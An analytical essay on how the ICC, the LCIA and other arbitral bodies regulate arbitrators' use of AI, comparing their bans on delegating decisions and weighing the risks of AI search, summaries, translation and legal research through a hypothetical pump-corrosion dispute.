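The ICC Court's scrutiny of draft awards would not help a suspicious party find out whether a chatbot had written the award. The Secretariat tells the parties when a draft arrives and whether the Court has approved it or will look at it again, but the Court's work is confidential. Parties may ask for the Court's reasons for certain decisions, such as those on challenges to arbitrators, but not for its approval of an award. If a reviewer suspected that a chatbot had written the draft and raised this with the tribunal, the party would not be told.

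### The task force and its protocol

The ICC has a task force on AI within its Commission on Arbitration and ADR, a body of over 1,400 members that studies practice, comments on proposed rule changes and publishes guides. The task force dates from 2025, according to *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, an overview by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The ICC's *Commission on Arbitration and ADR* page says the task force aims to offer practical guidance to arbitrators and parties while safeguarding the fundamental principles of dispute resolution. Its co-chairs are the practitioners Greg Falkof and Emily Hay, and Megan Ma of Stanford Law School.

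The survey that the task force launched in July also covers concerns about AI. CMS takes the choice of a task force over a new article as a sign that the ICC sees more need for targeted guidance than for a fixed rule. The firm presumes that the answers will feed into recommendations on disclosure, AI-generated evidence and how far a tribunal may use AI to make decisions, but the ICC has not committed itself to any of those topics.

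On 30 November 2026, a member of the task force told a conference in Miami that a framework would be available soon. Bolado (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360, in *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*, that it will maintain the arbitrator's decision-making mandate while allowing AI tools that improve efficiency. The ICC had not published the framework by early December.

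Almost everyone in the field already accepts both halves of that description, so it leaves the difficult points open. The protocol will be useful to the extent that it covers the middle cases, especially AI summaries of submissions, and settles whether arbitrators must tell the parties about them.

The protocol's legal weight will depend on how the ICC issues it. As a Commission report, it would be soft law. The ICC could go further by having the Secretariat write it into the Note, and Article 23(2) would then lead tribunals to it directly. Part III of the Note would be a convenient place, since it already lists Commission reports to which tribunals are "expected to give due consideration", including one from 2021 on using technology in arbitration. Even then, the techniques in the guidance would be optional, because Article 23(2) provides only that a tribunal's measures "may" include them.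 An arbitrator could depart from the protocol without breaking the Rules, unless the tribunal had adopted it in the case.

### The LCIA's revision

The LCIA's 2020 Rules took effect two years before ChatGPT came out. The law firm Faegre Drinker wrote in February 2026 that the LCIA had no AI guidance, and that parties might look to outside texts, particularly the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) guideline.

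The 2020 Rules do provide one useful opportunity to discuss AI. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that tribunals must consider with the parties, early in the case, whether to adopt information security measures, and that any directions the tribunal or the LCIA gives on the subject bind the parties. The pump tribunal could use that discussion to settle which AI tools may receive the plant's maintenance logs. Because the provision is about protecting data, a party that wanted to raise the tribunal's own use of AI in drafting would have to do so separately.

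The LCIA has been clearer about its own role. In *Why the LCIA and Other Leading Arbitral Institutions Are Speaking Up* (2026), Scherer, president of the LCIA Court, and Pavlovskaya, counsel at the LCIA, stress that institutions administer cases and tribunals decide them. The same distinction is the theme of a joint letter to the European Commission from the LCIA, the ICC and eight others. According to the article's note on the LCIA, the institution is designing and testing AI to support case management.

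The LCIA held a public consultation on its rules from 11 March to 11 May 2026. Charles Russell Speechlys' *LCIA Announces Consultation on Revising Arbitration Rules* (2026) counts thirteen themes and links the technology topics to the AI rules that the American arbitration provider JAMS published in 2024. The comparison is of limited use here because JAMS wrote those rules for disputes about AI, while the question for the LCIA is how arbitrators and parties may use it. Rigby (2026), in *The LCIA's future lies in careful renewal, not wholesale reinvention*, calls the AI theme "AI guardrails" and lists it with others, including cybersecurity, third-party funding and cost reform.

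Two law firms have published what they told the LCIA about AI. In *Helping to shape the next generation of the LCIA Rules*, Linklaters urges the LCIA to address the use of AI by both parties and tribunals. The rules would mostly encourage early discussion, and tribunals could give binding directions case by case. The firm wants more specific wording to confirm that the existing duty of confidentiality covers the use of AI tools, and to restate expressly that tribunals must not give up their decision-making function. It wants the restatement because experience with tribunal secretaries shows that problems arise when tribunals give up that function.

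Wade, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *RPC's submissions on the LCIA Rules Revision Consultation*, take nearly the opposite position. They ask the LCIA to avoid overly prescriptive procedures on AI, diversity, sustainability and disputes with states, and to keep one broadly drafted set of rules that parties and tribunals can adapt. Their general concern is that detailed procedures bring cost, delay and satellite disputes about the procedure itself.

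Linklaters and RPC disagree mainly on whether the rules should mention AI at all. Like RPC, Linklaters warns against an overly prescriptive approach, and RPC does not object in its published summary to a one-sentence reminder that arbitrators decide.

In June, Rigby quoted the LCIA's director-general, Kevin Nash, as saying that committees would review the submissions over the following months, a second round of comments would come later in the year, and the new rules would probably appear in 2027. Linklaters understood that the LCIA would publish a draft for the second round, but none had appeared by early December. The firm says the LCIA's stated priorities for the revision are cost management, less procedural friction and better tools for tribunals. Any article on AI in the new rules is likely to be short.

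### Rules or guidance

The Australian Centre for International Commercial Arbitration (ACICA, 2026) also asked its users about AI in a consultation, open until 18 May, on its next rules.

The best argument for a rule on AI is that it applies without anyone having to ask for it. If the ICC and the LCIA leave AI to guidance and case-by-case orders, someone must raise it at the first conference, which is awkward when the question is about the tribunal's own use. The plant's lawyers would have to ask the three people who will soon decide a $9 million claim whether they plan to delegate any of their work to AI, and many lawyers would not ask. A rule would settle the question before the tribunal is appointed, and a party with evidence of a breach could cite an article instead of arguing about the spirit of the Rules.

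The usual argument against putting AI provisions in arbitration rules is that the rules change too slowly. Wolters Kluwer calls a rulebook revised every five years "the wrong instrument for a technology that changes every five months". The ICC's last three versions date from 2017, 2021 and 2026, and the LCIA's next will come about seven years after its last. To amend the ICC Rules, the Court's president and Secretary General need a request from the Court's Bureau, a consultation with the Commission and the approval of the ICC's Executive Board, whereas the Secretariat needs only the Bureau's approval to issue guidance. Guidance also covers more cases. The 2026 Rules generally do not apply to a case that began in May 2026, but the Note of 1 June applies to every ICC case, whichever version of the Rules governs it. Outside the institutions, Ciarb's *Call for feedback* (2026) invited comments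 on its AI guideline only a year after Ciarb issued it.

A detailed rule can also make an award easier to challenge. Under the New York Convention, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement, which includes the institution's rules. Suppose the LCIA required arbitrators to disclose every use of generative AI, and an arbitrator looked up a limitation point in a legal database that generated a short answer with references. If the arbitrator did not think to disclose this, the losing side could challenge the award even though the three arbitrators had done the reasoning themselves. The challenge might fail, because courts do not refuse enforcement over every slip, but the winner would still spend time and money opposing it.

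These objections apply strongly to lists of tools, definitions of AI and disclosure duties, which would become outdated, but only weakly to a one-sentence rule that a tribunal may not delegate its decision to any person or technology. New models will not make that rule obsolete, and an arbitrator cannot breach it by accident while using a search engine.

The ICC made much the same division elsewhere in its 2026 revision. It moved the ban on delegating decisions to secretaries from its guidance into the Rules, left the list of permitted tasks in the Note, and removed the fixed list of case management techniques from the Rules. On that pattern, a ban on delegating decisions to AI belongs in Article 44 and the details belong in the coming protocol. The ICC could have added the ban in a few words when it redrafted the article. If it keeps to its usual interval, its next opportunity will come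 around 2030 or 2031, whereas the LCIA's 2027 text can still include the sentence that Linklaters proposed.

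## How other arbitral bodies word the limit

Several other arbitral bodies have already stated the limit in writing, which the ICC and the LCIA have not. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a Californian organisation that promotes arbitration in technology disputes, issued guidelines on AI in 2024. That October, Sweden's leading institution, the SCC Arbitration Institute, published its *Guide to the use of artificial intelligence* (2024), which is only a few pages long. In March 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) gave their arbitrators guidance on AI tools. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body based in London, issued its *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) the same month and updated it in September. The Vienna International Arbitral Centre, VIAC (2025), published a note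 in April.

The arbitration centre of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce (CAM-CCBC) and the China International Economic and Trade Arbitration Commission (CIETAC) also issued guidelines on AI within a day of each other in July 2025. Chambers' *CAM-CCBC Issues Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration* covers CAM-CCBC's, and the law firm Clifford Chance's *CIETAC Issues APAC's First Guidelines on Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) sets out the contents of CIETAC's. In Korea, KCAB International (2026) included provisions on AI in its arbitration rules.

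| Body | Date | Status | What an arbitrator may not hand to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMC | 2024 | Guidelines for any case that adopts them | Any part of the personal mandate |
| SCC | October 2024 | Guide that imposes no obligations | The decision, or the reasoning leading to it |
| AAA-ICDR | March 2025 | Guidance for its arbitrators | Control over decision-making |
| Ciarb | March 2025, updated September 2025 | Guideline for any case that adopts it | Decision-making powers; Ciarb also advises against delegating legal analysis, research and interpretation that could influence a decision |
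| VIAC | April 2025 | Non-binding note | Any decision that might affect the proceedings |
| CAM-CCBC | 17 July 2025 | Administrative guidance | Any decision |
| CIETAC | 18 July 2025 | Provisional guidelines, outside its rules | The decision, the analysis of facts and law, and the drafting of the reasoning |
| KCAB | 1 January 2026 | Binding rules | The article on AI contains no ban |

Every text except the Korean one reserves the decision to the arbitrators. The texts differ on how much of the related work the arbitrators must also do themselves.

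### The decision and the reasons for it

The Brazilian wording is the simplest, requiring that humans make all decisions. This is clear about who decides, but it leaves open the problem that the Yukos assistant raised. If the pump tribunal agrees that the plant wins and then asks a chatbot to find the reasons, a program has justified a decision that humans made.

The SCC states that tribunals cannot delegate "the decision or the reasoning leading to it to anyone or anything". This reasoning most naturally refers to the thinking that produced the result, not the paragraphs that record it. An arbitrator who has worked through the evidence, listed the reasons in order and asked a chatbot to turn them into prose has arguably not delegated either. But an arbitrator who supplies only the outcome has delegated the reasoning, even if they read the draft and agree with all of it.

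The SCC's words "anyone or anything" are also useful because they apply whether an arbitrator delegates to the software directly or through other people. VIAC and SVAMC bar arbitrators from delegating to an AI tool and leave the work of tribunal secretaries to other rules. That separation is awkward when an arbitrator gives a memorandum to a secretary and the secretary gives it to a chatbot.

CIETAC is the strictest about drafting. According to Clifford Chance, the tribunal itself must draft the award's reasoning and conclusions, so the arbitrator who gives a chatbot eight reasons to write up would be in breach. This is close to the ban on delegated drafting that Polkinghorne and Rosenberg proposed for secretaries. CIETAC accepts that AI can help to draft "arbitral documents", proofread and translate. An arbitrator could presumably write the reasons in Chinese and have software translate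 them into English, or have a drafting tool write the procedural history. It is less clear whether an arbitrator could ask AI to improve a clumsy paragraph, which is probably the most common use.

The AAA-ICDR's guidance seems to be the loosest. As Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) summarises it, arbitrators must keep complete control over decision-making, check AI output against primary sources, and disclose generative AI where it materially affects the process or the reasoning. The disclosure duty makes sense only if AI is sometimes allowed to affect the reasoning. Control is also compatible with someone else doing the work, as when a senior partner controls a brief that associates wrote. On this wording, an arbitrator could probably have AI draft a finding, check every source, adopt the text and tell the parties. In Yukos, the Hague Court of Appeal similarly asked whether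 the arbitrators had checked the text and chosen to take responsibility for it. The looser wording also suits the AAA-ICDR because it runs a service in which AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it.

The National Academy of Arbitrators, the North American body of labour arbitrators, took a similar position in its Advisory Opinion No. 28. According to Mondaq, the opinion treats AI as a "virtual assistant" and distinguishes using it as an aid from delegating the decision-making function to it.

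SVAMC's Guideline 6 has the broadest wording and perhaps the least certain meaning. It bars an arbitrator from delegating any part of the personal mandate, but there is no agreed list of the mandate's parts. An arbitrator who thinks the mandate includes reading the submissions will conclude that AI summaries may not replace that reading, while one who thinks the mandate is to decide will see little more than a ban on delegating the decision. More helpfully, the guideline also bars AI from replacing the arbitrator's independent analysis of the facts, the law and the evidence. An arbitrator may therefore use a tool alongside that analysis, but breaches the guideline by skipping it.

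VIAC draws the same distinction in almost the same terms, allowing AI to "facilitate" an arbitrator's analysis but not to replace it. It has no separate rule about who writes the reasons.

### Rulings before the award

A tribunal makes dozens of decisions before it reaches the merits, and not all the texts clearly cover them. The SCC's phrase "the decision" could mean only the award. VIAC clearly includes the earlier decisions, because arbitrators must keep full control over "any decision that might have an impact on the proceedings". Ciarb's advice refers to both procedural and substantive decisions.

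Suppose the pump maker asks the plant to produce sixty categories of maintenance records, and the plant objects to forty-five of them. Each disputed request comes with a short justification and a short objection. Under VIAC's wording, an arbitrator could not leave the forty-five rulings to software, although they are repetitive and tedious to write and software could produce them in minutes. That seems right, even though none of the rulings decides who wins. If the software refuses the request for the filter logs, the pump maker may lose its only proof that the filters were at fault, and careful human reasoning in the award could not replace that proof.

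In P v Q, Popplewell expected each arbitrator to bring independent judgment to rulings of this kind. VIAC's wider wording therefore matches English law on tribunal secretaries better than a rule covering only the award would.

VIAC's phrase "might have an impact" is very broad. Even moving a hearing from the morning to the afternoon could affect the proceedings if a witness is in another time zone. The wording causes few problems in practice because VIAC objects only to the tool making the decision, so an arbitrator can let software propose a timetable and then decide whether to accept it.

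### Legal research

The bodies differ most on research. In paragraph 8.2 of its guideline, Ciarb advises arbitrators against using AI tools for legal research, or to analyse and interpret the law and the facts, if this could influence a procedural or substantive decision. The condition hardly narrows the advice, because arbitrators normally research the law in order to decide something. Ciarb also defines an AI tool broadly, as any tool or platform that relies on, incorporates or uses some form of AI, which probably covers the search function of a modern legal database. It has a separate, narrower definition for generative tools but did not use it here.

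Other bodies treat research as an ordinary use of AI. The SCC Arbitration Institute lists legal research first among existing uses, and CIETAC includes it in a similar list. Those lists cover counsel as well as arbitrators, so they are weak evidence of what an arbitrator may do. But the SCC also encourages tribunals to disclose any AI they use to research and interpret the facts and the law, which it would have no reason to do if the use were improper.

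Ciarb probably did not mean to go so far. Elsewhere in the guideline, it praises AI research tools as better than traditional search and rates the risk of searching the case documents with AI as likely far lower than the risk of having AI decide an issue. The strongest evidence is paragraph 8.3, where Ciarb advises arbitrators to do their own research with AI-generated information "as a supportive tool". They could not do so if the previous paragraph had ruled out AI research altogether. The most sensible reading stresses the word "delegating". An arbitrator may search with AI but should not treat the results as the only research needed on a point that matters. Read this way, Ciarb's position is close to VIAC's.

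Mondaq concludes that Ciarb, SVAMC and the National Academy set the same limit in different words. That is true of the decision itself, but Ciarb's wording on research, read literally, goes well beyond the others', and a losing party would quote it.

A serious argument for the strict version is that whoever picks the authorities shapes the answer. If an AI search returns seven judgments that favour the pump maker's reading of the warranty and misses the one that favours the plant's, an arbitrator who reads all seven with care will still get a distorted picture of the law. Ciarb lists a related risk. Arbitrators have an implicit duty to consider all of the parties' arguments and exhibits, not only a selection made by a tool, and Ciarb adds that using AI to identify the relevant law may carry the same risk.

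Arbitrators have relied on other people's selections of authorities for as long as there have been textbooks and digests. Counsel usually supply the main authorities, and each side has good reason to look for judgments the other left out. Many arbitrators would also breach a ban on AI research without knowing it, because the main databases now have AI built in. Paragraph 8.3 protects the parties better than a literal reading of 8.2 would, because arbitrators can follow it.

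Ciarb asked users in 2026 for comments on the guideline, and Mondaq's comparison in September still described the 2025 text. If Ciarb revises it, one added sentence in 8.2 would remove the doubt, for instance by confirming that arbitrators may use AI to find authorities if they then read them and look for others.

### Which texts bind anyone

The Korean rules bind the parties because, under Article 3.1, they form part of the arbitration agreement. But Article 16.5 only encourages the tribunal to discuss with the parties the implications of AI tools and guidelines for using them, at the first case management conference or at another suitable stage. A tribunal that never holds the discussion breaks no rule. The discussion covers use by "any party or arbitrator", so the tribunal's own use of AI is already a suggested topic and the plant's lawyers would not have to raise it themselves.

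A party to a KCAB case who discovers that AI made the decision would have to rely on the general articles, much as in an ICC case. Article 6 obliges the tribunal to act in the spirit of the rules and to make every effort to produce an enforceable award, so the argument on Wolters Kluwer's blog about the ICC's Article 46 also applies to KCAB cases, with the same weaknesses. The party could also cite KCAB's definition of a tribunal secretary as a person who helps with "administrative and procedural tasks", which is narrower than the ICC's list of permitted work. If a supervised lawyer with a duty of impartiality may not go beyond such tasks, it is hard to see why a program should be allowed to.

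The texts with an express ban are all soft law. The SCC states on its *SCC policies & guides* page that its policies "should not be treated as additional arbitration rules", and anything the parties have agreed overrides its AI guide. Clifford Chance describes CIETAC's guidelines as best practice recommendations outside the arbitration rules, and the parties' agreement on AI generally prevails over them too. Even in Vienna, VIAC's note applies only if the arbitrators and the parties agree to use it. They should then agree which tools it covers, because VIAC thought that any definition of AI would soon be out of date.

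The AAA-ICDR has also published *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*, which replace its general principles of November 2023 and offer guidance to arbitrators, advocates and administrators. In the standards, it "encourages" those groups to apply them. By contrast, the AAA's rules for its AI arbitrator are binding, but only on parties who opt into that service.

These bodies use firm language in documents with little legal force. The SCC tells tribunals what they "cannot" do in a guide that it wrote "without imposing specific obligations". The firm wording makes sense because a Stockholm arbitrator who lets a chatbot decide the case breaches the personal mandate whether or not the SCC has published a guide. The guide only describes how that duty applies to software. A text's legal status matters much more where the text goes beyond existing duties. No general rule of arbitration law obliges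 arbitrators to draft the reasoning themselves or to keep AI out of their research, so CIETAC's rule on drafting and Ciarb's advice on research have force only where someone has adopted them.

Commentators tend to make the texts sound stricter than they are. Pinsent Masons attributes the words "shall not transfer its decision-making power to AI" to Ciarb, but those words are not in the September 2025 text, which says arbitrators "should not relinquish" their powers. Mondaq's *Governing AI In Arbitration And The CIArb AI Guideline* correctly calls the guideline non-mandatory soft law but then says it "imposes obligations" to verify AI output, where Ciarb again wrote "should". In the part about arbitrators' own use of AI, Ciarb uses "shall" for only one duty, taking responsibility for every aspect of the award.

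Under paragraph 3.4, using AI does not reduce anyone's responsibility unless the tribunal and the parties expressly agree otherwise in writing. Paragraph 8.4, on responsibility for the award, contains no such exception. The drafters apparently did not settle whether the parties could release their arbitrators from responsibility for an AI tool's mistakes.

Some major arbitration rules still don't mention AI, including the 2025 rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre and the rules of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, according to Mondaq. However, UNCITRAL devoted part of a February 2026 colloquium to arbitrators' use of AI and its effect on enforcement. More guidance is likely from the United States, where the AAA set up four working groups in September 2026, including one on AI evidence and arbitration procedure.

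### How a guideline enters an ICC or LCIA case

An ICC or LCIA tribunal is most likely to use the SVAMC or Ciarb texts, because they were written for arbitration generally, while the SCC, VIAC and CIETAC wrote theirs for their own cases.

The parties can adopt a guideline in the contract or after a dispute has begun, and both bodies supply model wording. If the parties do nothing, the tribunal can adopt one by procedural order after consulting them. In an ICC case, Articles 20 and 23(2) give it this authority. In the pump case, seated in London, the English Arbitration Act leaves procedure to the tribunal, subject to the parties' right to agree on it. Ciarb's guideline does not displace the institution's rules, so the LCIA's ban on delegating decisions to a secretary would still apply.

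The force of Ciarb's guideline depends on the wording used to adopt it. Ciarb's short template order provides that the tribunal and the other participants "shall be guided by" the guideline, which is mostly worded with "should". An arbitrator under that order who researched the warranty with a chatbot could plausibly claim to have considered the advice and departed from it for good reason. Ciarb's template agreement between the parties is much firmer. Under it, the tribunal "shall not" delegate any decision-making responsibility to an AI tool and must independently analyse the facts, the law and the evidence. However, the agreement leaves out the guideline's advice against delegating research.

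The agreement is the better model for most parties because it makes the core of the non-delegation rule binding and leaves the doubtful part as advice. But one of its clauses says the guideline prevails if the two conflict, so a lawyer might argue that the guideline's "should" replaces the agreement's "shall". The argument ought to fail, because an arbitrator can comply with both at once, but the parties could avoid it by deleting the clause.

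Parties who make the whole guideline mandatory take on a risk, because a court can refuse to enforce an award if the arbitration departed from the agreed procedure. Once paragraph 8.2 is part of that procedure, the losing party can rely on its rule against AI research, and a single footnote citing a database's AI summary may be enough to show a breach. The plant and the pump maker could prevent this by stating in their agreement that searching a legal database is permitted.

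A guideline can also matter even if nobody in the case adopted it, because counsel who challenge an arbitrator will cite it as evidence of what the profession considers proper. In England its weight would probably be limited, because Popplewell held in P v Q that ignoring best practice on secretaries is not in itself a failure to conduct the case properly. The more these bodies agree on a point, the easier it will be to persuade a court that it is part of the arbitrator's existing duty. They agree almost completely about the decision itself, so a party bringing a challenge on that ground would hardly need the guidelines. They disagree about research, so if one party cited Ciarb's paragraph 8.2 against an arbitrator, the other would cite Stockholm's list.

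## Which tasks count as help and which count as deciding

Almost all of these bodies would stop the pump tribunal from asking software who wins. Few of the texts answer more specific questions, such as whether an arbitrator with 400 pages of submissions to read may have a chatbot summarise them. VIAC lists no tasks. Ciarb's *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) includes a template order on "High Risk AI Use", a category that includes any use that might exert a non-human influence on the award. But the template leaves blanks for examples and for uses that do not count, so each tribunal must sort the tasks itself.

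### Three tiers from the rules on secretaries

The Wolters Kluwer post on the ICC's silence about AI contains a more complete proposal. The ICC's Note bars secretaries from deciding and lists the work they may do. The post's author argues that both provisions depend on the task and not on who performs it, so they apply to a machine as readily as to a person. The author sorts uses of AI into three tiers:

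- **Mechanical:** search, retrieval, translation, transcription, formatting, and checking a citation against a real database. The tool locates material and does not compose any, so the arbitrator need not disclose it.
- **Generative-assistive:** summarising the record, drafting chronologies and factual narrative, and writing memoranda on the law. The arbitrator must tell the parties, check every output against its source and still review the file personally.
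- **Decisional:** weighing evidence, evaluating arguments, and generating the award's reasoning or conclusions. An arbitrator may not give this work to AI even if the parties agree.

The ICC has not adopted this reading. The table applies it to the main tasks in a tribunal's work.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Tier in the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and retrieval | The file and a query | A list of documents | Mechanical |
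| Transcription | A recording of the hearing | A written record | Mechanical |
| Translation | A document in another language | The same document in the tribunal's language | Mechanical |
| Evidence review | Exhibits and a question of fact | An account of what they show | Decisional if it weighs them |
| Summaries and chronologies | Submissions, statements, emails | A shorter text or a list of dates | Generative-assistive |
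| Legal research | A point of law | Authorities, often with commentary | Mechanical for the authorities, generative-assistive for the commentary |
| Asking a legal question | An issue the tribunal must decide | An answer with reasons | Decisional if it evaluates the arguments |
| Testing a tentative view | The arbitrator's provisional conclusion | Objections to it | Not mentioned |
| Calculating damages | Figures and assumptions | A sum of money | Not mentioned |
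| Assessing witnesses | Statements and transcripts | Contradictions, or a view on credibility | Decisional for credibility |
| Drafting the background | The procedural file and submissions | The history and each side's case | Generative-assistive |
| Drafting the reasons | The issues, the evidence and perhaps the result | Findings in finished prose | Decisional |

The proposal rightly bases its conditions on a tool's output rather than the product's name. If a legal database answers one query with five judgments and a paragraph explaining them, the conditions would apply only to the paragraph, because that is the part that could end up in the award. This test works well for invented precedents, which cause harm when they appear in an award, but badly for omissions, which leave no text to trace.

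### What a search leaves out

Counsel have used software to review documents for over a decade. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which many tribunals follow, expressly allow for this in Article 3.3(a)(ii). The 2023 draft of SVAMC's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Arbitration*, which was published in final form in 2024, listed proper and improper uses. SVAMC warned readers not to rely on the draft, but its examples are more specific than most that other bodies have offered. One use it lists as proper is picking out documents that answer the other side's request, provided that the party discloses its method in enough detail for the other side to object.

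With that information, the other side can question the search, demand more documents or produce an email the search missed. Neither side can do this when a tribunal relies on AI to interpret the evidence.

Suppose the parties have put 40,000 emails and maintenance logs into a shared database that is part of the record, and 400 of them are relevant to why the pumps corroded. The presiding arbitrator searches the database with an AI tool, which returns 1,800 documents, including 360 (90%) of the relevant ones. At one minute per document, the arbitrator can read the 1,800 in 30 hours, while reading the whole database would take 667 hours.

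The other 40 documents that matter are among the 38,200 that the tool did not return. The arbitrator cannot know this without reading them all, so a sensible arbitrator has someone check a random sample of 1,500. On average, the sample will contain 1,500 × 40 ÷ 38,200, or about 1.6, of the missing documents. But each missing document has about a 96% chance of being left out, so there is about a 20% chance (0.96⁴⁰) that the sample contains none of them, and the arbitrator may then conclude that the tool missed nothing.

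If a sample of 1,500 documents contains none that the tool missed, the arbitrator can be 95% confident only that the tool missed fewer than about 75, because a sample of that size would contain none of 75 missed documents about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40, someone would have to check about 2,800 documents.

Finding one or two in the sample shows that the tool misses documents, but any particular missed document has only about a 4% chance of being in the sample. If one of the 40 is an email in which the pump maker's engineer admits that the steel was below grade, the check will almost certainly miss it, even though that email may matter more than the other 39 put together.

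The documents the tool misses are also unlikely to be random. It may miss handwritten logs that scanned badly, or emails that refer to the steel by a supplier's code. If most of the handwritten logs come from the plant, most of the missed evidence will too. A sample large enough to estimate how many documents were missed may still contain too few of them to show that pattern.

When counsel for both sides search the same database, each side is a check on the other. If each search independently missed 10% of the 400 important documents, both would miss only about 4 of them. In practice, both searches would probably miss some of the same badly scanned pages, so the number would be higher. But each side has a strong reason to find what the other missed.

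A tribunal that reads only what the tool returns therefore lets software determine which evidence counts, and may not realize it. The tribunal can avoid most of this danger by reading every exhibit the parties cite and using the tool only to look for more. Suppose there are 400 important documents, of which the submissions cite 300 and the tool misses 40. If the tool is equally likely to miss cited and uncited documents, the submissions cite 30 of the 40 it missed, and the tribunal will read those anyway. That leaves 10 documents that neither side thought worth citing, and the parties can fairly be expected to bear that loss. The proposal treats search as mechanical and attaches no conditions, which is right only when the search adds to the arbitrator's reading rather than replacing it.

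Evidence review goes further than search because the arbitrator asks the tool what the emails show about the steel's grade, not just which emails mention it. The answer is a draft finding of fact. SVAMC's draft lists it as improper for an arbitrator to use an AI assessment of the evidence in a decision without independently analysing the facts, the law and the evidence.

Some newer tools search, summarize and draft without stopping. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that small skews add up across these steps even though no single step looks like an error. If each of the three steps kept 90% of what mattered, the final draft would reflect about 73% of it. The firm recommends human checks throughout the process, not only a final read-through.

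### Transcripts and translations

Ciarb counts transcription among the benefits of AI because it costs a fraction of what a stenographer charges. A dropped word can decide an issue. If the plant's engineer testified that staff "did not" bypass the filters and the transcript has "did", the plant may lose on that line alone. But the parties' lawyers were in the room, and they normally receive the transcript and can correct it, so such an error seldom survives. Transcription is the safest task on the list, provided that everyone works from the same transcript.

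Translation is riskier than transcription, although the two are grouped together. Suppose the pump maker's sales office wrote to the plant in Spanish that the steel "debería" (should) resist seawater. If a tool translates this as "will", a cautious forecast looks more like a warranty. The plant's Spanish speakers would be unlikely to point out a mistake in their favour, so the pump maker's lawyers would have to catch it. They can do so only if the translation is in the record, which it is not when an arbitrator translates an exhibit privately.

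Machine translation does not fit the definition of the mechanical tier, because the tool composes every sentence it produces. A tribunal would do better to use it to identify which documents matter, and to ask the parties for an agreed translation of any passage on which the decision depends.

Ciarb also suggests that AI may help in "harmonising the interpretation" of documents and statements in several languages. An arbitrator should read this narrowly. Using the same English word for the same Spanish term throughout is clerical work. But if the Spanish and English versions of the pump contract give different warranty periods, harmonising them means choosing one, which is a decision about the contract.

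### Summaries and chronologies

Summaries are popular, but the guidance on them is not fully settled. The ICC lets a secretary summarise the parties' positions for the award, subject to the tribunal's review. SVAMC's draft goes further and gives document summaries for internal use as an example of something nobody needs to disclose, without distinguishing a lawyer's summaries from an arbitrator's. The Wolters Kluwer post would require an arbitrator to disclose AI summaries and check every output against its source.

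Suppose the search did find the email about the below-grade steel, and the plant's closing submission cites it once, on page 212. The arbitrator has AI summarize the 400-page submission in 12 pages, and the summary omits the email. The arbitrator then checks each sentence of the summary against the submission, and every sentence is accurate.

The arbitrator has verified every output, as the proposal requires, but still does not know about the email the summary left out. Checking a summary against its source catches false statements, but finding an omission requires reading the source in full. The test of whether AI text can enter the award does not help either, because the harm comes from what the tool omitted.

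The proposal's last condition covers this situation, because the arbitrator must still review the file personally, as paragraph 210 of the ICC's Note requires. An arbitrator who reads the submission will reach page 212. But this removes much of the reason for having a summary, since it can no longer safely save reading time. It can still help someone who has read the 400 pages find a passage again, or show someone about to read them how the case fits together. A summary is therefore help when the arbitrator also reads the original, but it may settle the issue when the arbitrator does not.

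The tribunal could instead ask each side for a 12-page summary of its own case. The plant's lawyers would not leave out their best email, and if they did, the plant would have little reason to blame the tribunal.

The losing party has only a limited remedy if the omission reaches the award. In an ICC case, a party has 30 days from receiving the award to ask for an additional award on any claim the tribunal failed to decide. If a summary left out the plant's whole counterclaim for lost production and the award did not mention it, the plant could use this procedure. It could not do so for an overlooked email, because the procedure covers only claims, and an email is evidence.

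Chronologies have the same weakness. Software extracts dated events from the file and lists them in order, and the choice of events can suggest a cause. A chronology that records the filters failing in March and the first rust in April, but leaves out a failed steel test from the previous autumn, makes the plant's maintenance look like the cause of the rust, even if every entry is correct. SVAMC's draft accepts an arbitrator's use of AI to generate timelines of key facts if the arbitrator double-checks them against the underlying sources. This check is more useful if the arbitrator also compares the timeline with the chronologies each side has filed, since the two sides will have left out different things.

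### Legal research

Under SVAMC's draft, it is proper to use AI to research or summarise legal authorities in an outside database, as long as the user shares no confidential information. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts legal research in the same group of tasks as analysing the parties' legal arguments. The two are hard to separate in a modern research tool, because an arbitrator who asks for cases on late notice of defects gets both a list and a paragraph explaining which outcome the cases support.

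Like a document search, the list can influence the result through what it leaves out. But the parties have briefed the law, and an arbitrator who reads their authorities first will notice if the list looks one-sided. The paragraph needs more care, because reading it before the cases is likely to affect how the arbitrator interprets them.

Research can also produce an argument that neither side made. For example, the tool might suggest that the plant lost its rights by complaining too late under the United Nations sales convention, which neither side has cited. According to Mondaq, many legal systems allow arbitrators, to differing degrees, to research and apply the law themselves. But a tribunal that decides the case on a new point without hearing the parties may deny them the chance to present their case, and a court can refuse to enforce an award for that reason. It is safer to write to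 both sides and invite comments. SVAMC's draft similarly lists it as improper for an arbitrator to research the substance of the dispute with generative AI and base the decision on the results without telling the parties.

An arbitrator who thought of the sales convention unaided would face the same problem. But AI tools easily produce many arguments that neither party raised, so arbitrators who use them will have to decide more often whether a point is new enough to put to the parties.

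### Asking for an answer, and asking for objections

The presiding arbitrator might paste both closing submissions into a secure tool and ask which side has the stronger argument about the filters. Mondaq gives similar examples, such as asking whether the claimant is entitled to damages or how the tribunal should decide an objection to its jurisdiction. In each case, the tool would be weighing competing positions and reaching a conclusion, which is the tribunal's job.

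The guidance differs on such a prompt. Under the three-tier proposal, an arbitrator may never use AI to evaluate arguments. SVAMC's draft includes an example in which an arbitrator acts improperly by having AI "score" the parties' submissions for persuasiveness without disclosing it, even after checking the output for accuracy. Because the example illustrates the guideline on disclosure, it leaves open whether an arbitrator could score the submissions openly. For Mondaq, the answer depends on what the arbitrator asks the tool to do and how they use the output. Of these approaches, Mondaq's is closest to Popplewell's treatment of secretaries' opinions in P v Q.

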